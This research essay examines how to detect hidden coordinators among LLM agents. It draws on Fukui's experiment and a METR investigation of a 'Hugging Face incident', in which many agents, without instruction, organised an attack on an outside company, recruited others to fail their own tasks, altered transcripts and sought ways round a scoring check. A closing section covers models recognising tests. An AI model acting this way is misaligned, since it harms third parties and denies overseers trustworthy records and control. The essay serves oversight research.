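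The experiment had two tasks of 15 turns each. In the first, an automated housing facility made increasingly abusive demands and finally asked the group to choose someone to send out into freezing weather. This task had 150 main runs, 25 for each combination of structure and instructions, and 30 exploratory runs. In the second, the group reviewed a software specification that contained a logical contradiction, a security hole and an ethical problem with collecting employees' data. This faulty specification was used in 125 runs, and a clean one in 60.

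A search of the workers' output for words such as "orchestrator" and "censored" produced 16 hits in 260 checks. Fukui read the hits and found none about the coordinator, so the workers had apparently not noticed it.

The main outcome was a "dissociation index", which rises with the share of actions that are private monologue and the number of protective words, and falls with the number of sexual words. Under heavy instructions, groups with a hidden coordinator averaged 0.65 on this index, compared with −0.34 for groups with a visible leader. The difference was 0.975 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.48 to 1.55. Flat groups averaged −0.08, not significantly different from groups with a visible leader. Structure accounted for about 16 per cent of the variance in the index, whereas the instructions had no significant effect.

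In every structure, heavy instructions did reduce two other counts by about one standard deviation or more: words that suggest deliberation and references to fellow agents as individuals. A second index, which rises with sexual words and falls with protective words, was highest in groups with a hidden coordinator and base instructions.

The results by role are more useful for finding a coordinator. These are averages under heavy instructions.

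| | Visible leader | Its workers | Hidden coordinator | Its workers | Agents in flat groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of actions that were private monologue | 0.215 | 0.054 | 0.437 | 0.112 | 0.061 |
| Words of public speech | 1,433 | 1,238 | 981 | 1,143 | 1,336 |

The visible leader spoke 0.80 standard deviations more in public than its workers, while the hidden coordinator spoke 0.84 standard deviations less than its workers. In private monologue, the hidden coordinator and its workers differed by 3.56 standard deviations. The workers with a hidden coordinator wrote 0.50 standard deviations more private monologue than agents in flat groups, and they differed more from one another.

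Fukui interprets the coordinator's retreat into monologue as dissociation caused by invisible power. A simpler explanation is that the coordinator's instructions said the other members could not directly see its statements, which gave it less reason to speak publicly. Groups with a hidden coordinator used slightly fewer protective words than the other groups, which lowers the index, so their higher index must come almost entirely from monologue. About half of the extra monologue, compared with visible-leader groups, came from the coordinator.

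The effect on the workers is more interesting, because they had the same instructions as the agents in flat groups and did not know that a coordinator existed. Any difference between the workers and those agents must come from what the first agent did, how its edits appeared, or chance. Chance is a serious possibility. If each of the 25 runs per condition counts as one observation, the interval around an effect of 0.50 runs from about −0.06 to 1.06, which includes zero. Fukui's analysis by role was also post hoc and not preregistered.

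Performance on the second task hardly varied. By keyword scoring, the group detected at least one error in all 125 runs with the faulty specification, and each of the three errors in at least 98 per cent of them. Fukui concludes that judging these systems by their output would miss the effects of a hidden coordinator. But the scoring was generous, since all 60 runs with the clean specification also contained at least one of the keywords. Because every group scored at or near the maximum, the task could not have shown an effect on performance even if there was one.

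Fukui also piloted Llama 3.3 70B on this task. The share of runs in which any error was detected fell from 89 to 62 to 11 per cent over three rounds, but there were only 26 runs altogether. The confirmatory results therefore come from one model, mostly at one randomness setting. They also rely on keyword counts that nobody has systematically checked against human judgement.

### Which measures could have found the coordinator

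Fukui did not compute any of the measures of control, so we can only infer what their values would have been. The study's outcomes, word counts and error detection, do not measure whether the workers did what the coordinator wanted.

Ranking agents by message volume would probably have identified the visible leader, which on average had the highest word count in its group, but not the hidden coordinator, which spoke less than its workers.

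The graph would have been misleading in a different way. Suppose an observer sees what the workers saw, and the coordinator reads their public speech but sends nothing under its own name. The graph then has 12 edges among the four workers and one from each worker to the coordinator. Global reaching centrality is 0.25, flow hierarchy is 0.25 and trophic incoherence is 0.75. These scores indicate a weak hierarchy with the coordinator at the bottom, because it receives from everyone and writes to no one. If the log recorded the real author of the policy updates, every pair of agents would have edges in both directions, and the scores would show no hierarchy, just as they would for the visible-leader and flat groups.

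Ablation could have identified the coordinator if the outcome measured was each worker's next action. With task success as the outcome, it would almost certainly have found nothing, because the flat groups also detected errors in every run. A sensible reference state would be a system that passes on all messages unedited, since removing the scheduled updates altogether would also remove the workers' summaries.

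The best test seems to be changing one policy update. The experimenter could replay each run from one of the three scheduled turns, substitute another update that the coordinator might have written, and compare the workers' next actions. This could show only that the updates influence the workers. To trace that influence to the coordinator, the experimenter would also have to change the coordinator's decision and see whether the update changed.

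Transfer entropy would have been hard to apply to these runs. Each run contained only three updates, and the facility's demands changed on the same schedule in every run, so all the agents' behaviour shifted together. Comparing the same turn across the 25 runs of a condition might be enough to detect a strong coordinator, but only if the coordinator's updates differed between runs and the observer sorted the updates and the workers' responses into a few categories.

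Fukui proposes monitoring the ratio of private monologue to public speech. This ratio would have identified the first agent in both kinds of coordinated group, where that agent's monologue share was about four times that of its workers. But the ratio measures an agent's circumstances instead of its effect on others, and an agent without followers might also write mostly to itself. Calculating the ratio also requires access to private text.

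There is some direct evidence that testing actions can help when messages show no coordination. *Beyond the Transcript* (Kaur, Chari and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a controlled auction, a monitor that included counterfactual influence on actions could detect coordination absent from the transcript.

Fukui's set-up could also support a leader test, in which the experimenter has a different agent write the policy updates but keeps everything the workers see in the same form. A working measure should then identify the new coordinator. Comparing the visible and hidden groups is not a clean record test, because their workers had different information and behaved differently.

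### Who assigned work in the Hugging Face incident

Nobody had appointed a coordinator in the Hugging Face incident, but investigators later identified several. OpenAI allowed two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to work on its premises for six days. They studied the messages and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, which included the agents' private reasoning.

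One agent assigned an unusually large amount of work to others. It had taken over the notes of an earlier agent with the same task, and it wrote in its reasoning that there were "too many duplicate efforts". METR estimates that it sent about 10 per cent of all assignments while it was active. Its share was closer to 20 per cent on 9 July and fell to about 5 per cent by 11 July, as it became less active and other coordinators became more active.

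The agents that received these assignments often delegated parts of them. The investigators randomly sampled 30 agents and found that 9 had at some point received work that traced back to this agent, directly or through others. Because the sample is small, the 95 per cent interval is wide, from about 17 to 48 per cent, which would be 200 to 575 agents out of 1,200. Even 200 is far more agents than a human manager could follow individually.

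Assignments are better evidence of direction than a count of messages, because an assignment is at least an attempt to change what another agent does. The investigators could also confirm who wrote the messages, using a better record than most observers will have. They traced 100 random messages and found the exact action that produced 93 of them and a likely author for another 6.

Still, the number of assignments does not measure influence, because agents might have done the same work without them. Suppose 100 agents receive an assignment and 90 carry it out. If 85 of the 90 would have done the work anyway, the influence is only 0.05, and if 5 would have, it is 0.85. This matters here because many agents were already working on these projects when the coordinator began making assignments, and they all had similar goals. The investigation shows how assignments spread, but not what the agents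 would have done without them.

Compliance is stronger evidence of control when the agents had good reason to refuse. The coordinator asked certain agents to act as recruiters, who looked for agents about to run out of resources and persuaded them to try experiments that could make them fail their own tasks. Some agents did so, although others volunteered. An agent that sacrifices its own score at a recruiter's request probably would not have done so otherwise, like the drivers who turn left for Dahl's policeman.

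Counting assignments can also miss influence. On 11 July, after one agent posted a discovery, hundreds of agents left other work to join the attack. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for some hours took part, at least briefly. The agent with the 10 per cent share was not one of the attack's main coordinators. An agent that shares a useful discovery may change more behaviour than one that sends hundreds of assignments.

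The investigators came closest to measuring influence in an appendix, where an AI model rated, from 1 to 5, how much each message changed what its reader did. They squared the ratings, so that a message rated 5 counted 25 times as much as one rated 1, and added up the squares for each area of work. Adding them up by sender instead would give a rough ranking of influential agents. But the model based its ratings only on what happened after the agent read the message, without a second run in which the same agent read something else.

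The end of the incident resembles an ablation but is weak evidence of the coordinators' influence. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same time, including all eleven that an AI model had classified as the most important coordinators of the attack. Activity then fell sharply. But the agents that stopped also included many that had been doing the work, and the attack had not produced the results the agents wanted, so both factors could have contributed to the fall. Another agent was coordinating others by 13 July, and such a replacement would make the effect of removing only the coordinators harder to measure too.

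A replay might have settled the question, but the investigators could not query the model that ran about 95 per cent of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access after the incident. They could query GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran most or all of the rest. But replaying the deactivated model's decisions with GPT-5.6 Sol would measure how GPT-5.6 Sol responds to assignments, and the deactivated model might have responded differently.

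An investigator may be able to estimate the coordinator's influence without a replay, because some agents had exactly the same task. The investigator could compare how often agents did the work when they received a particular assignment with how often their duplicates did it without the assignment. The coordinator did not choose recipients at random, so the comparison would have to account for differences such as remaining budget. It would still come much closer to measuring influence than a count of assignments would.

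The record was also incomplete. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95 per cent of the unauthorised communication on the platform it ran on, and the investigators found evidence of some elsewhere. Their transcripts covered a little over 90 per cent of the activity on the board. Agents had altered entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, although all the alterations the investigators found were small tests. These problems are unlikely to change the broad picture of many agents giving and taking assignments, but they could affect how the coordinators are ranked, because a few missing messages from one agent can have more influence than thousands of others.

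A bigger concern is the analysis's heavy use of AI. Most transcripts were extremely long, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read and classify them, and could check only part of its work. They caught some errors and expect others remain. METR describes the assignment shares as uncertain because they come from comparing two ways of classifying messages. It also warns that the model tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated they were. Such exaggeration would make the group look more hierarchical than it was.

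The evidence fits a group with several part-time coordinators better than one with a single controller. METR shows convincingly that agents organised others on a large scale without being told to. But the busiest assigner it describes sent only a minority of the assignments, even at its peak, and its share fell by about three quarters in two days, so any account of who was in charge would have to specify the day.

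### Agents that recognise a test

An intervention measures what agents do during an experiment. If the agents can tell they are in an experiment, they may behave differently in ordinary operation, so the measured influence may not apply there.

Language models can often detect when they are being tested. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), all the models it examined distinguish tests from real use somewhere in their internal processing. It also describes an outside evaluator that declined to judge whether a frontier model was misaligned, because the model's outputs mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

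It is less clear how much recognising a test changes what models do. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) distinguishes recognising a test from acting on that recognition. It cites Sheshadri and colleagues, who found a compliance gap (a difference in how readily a model complies in different settings) above 1 per cent in only 5 of 25 models, and Knecht and colleagues, who found that models' remarks about being tested had little connection with their behaviour. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) lists other recent papers whose titles state that such awareness inflates measured safety, and that models score as safer when they know how evaluations are designed. The effect probably depends on the model and the kind of test, so an experimenter cannot assume it is negligible.

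Agents that recognize an evaluation may still behave badly. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents knew they were in an evaluation and still attacked a company outside it. Their beliefs about the scoring strongly affected what they did. They already had answers that would have earned full marks, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts, so they spent days looking for ways around a check that did not exist.

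For measures of influence, it matters which agent recognises the test. A leader that suspects a test may stop giving orders, which would ruin a measure based on observation. Forcing the leader's decision avoids this problem because the experimenter chooses the order. But if the workers stop following the leader whenever they suspect a test, this method will underestimate the leader's influence.

The size of the possible error depends on how often the workers recognise the test. Let $r$ be the share of runs in which they do, and suppose it is the same whichever option the experimenter forces. If $I_u$ is the influence when they do not recognise the test and $I_r$ the influence when they do, the measured influence is

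$$I = (1-r)\,I_u + r\,I_r.$$

Even if nothing else is known about $I_r$, it must lie between −1 and 1. A measured influence of 0.6 with recognition in 10 per cent of runs therefore means that $I_u$ is between 0.56 and 0.78. If recognition occurs in half of the runs, the same measurement means that $I_u$ is between 0.2 and 1. A measured influence of 0 would then be compatible with any value of $I_u$, so recognition undermines a finding of no influence more easily than a finding of strong influence.

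These bounds fail if the intervention reveals to the workers that they are being tested. Suppose A normally picks option 1, and an order to pick 0 makes the workers suspicious half of the time. When they are suspicious they toss a coin, so they pick 1 in 30 per cent of the runs with this order, instead of 10 per cent. The measured influence is then 0.6, although the real influence is 0.8. If the suspicious workers always picked 1 instead, the measured influence would be 0.35. An empty message or a missing teammate could easily have the same effect, which is another reason to prefer a replacement message that the agent might have written.

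Counting how often agents mention a test gives only a minimum for $r$, because a model may recognise a test without saying so. A more direct check is to measure the same influence in an obviously artificial setting and again in a copy of the agents' normal work. If the two results agree, recognition probably matters little. Fukui's first task would be a poor choice for the second setting, because its scenario, in which agents work for a building that threatens to freeze them, is unlike the work of most real teams of agents. The check on the workers in that experiment looked for signs that they had noticed the coordinator, so it would not have shown whether they had noticed the test.

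Paired replay gives agents far fewer chances to notice an experiment than changing one order after another while they keep running. An agent restarted from a recorded point has no memory of earlier replays, so it cannot learn from repetition that it is being tested. If the recorded point comes from ordinary work and the new message is plausible, the agent has little reason to suspect a test.
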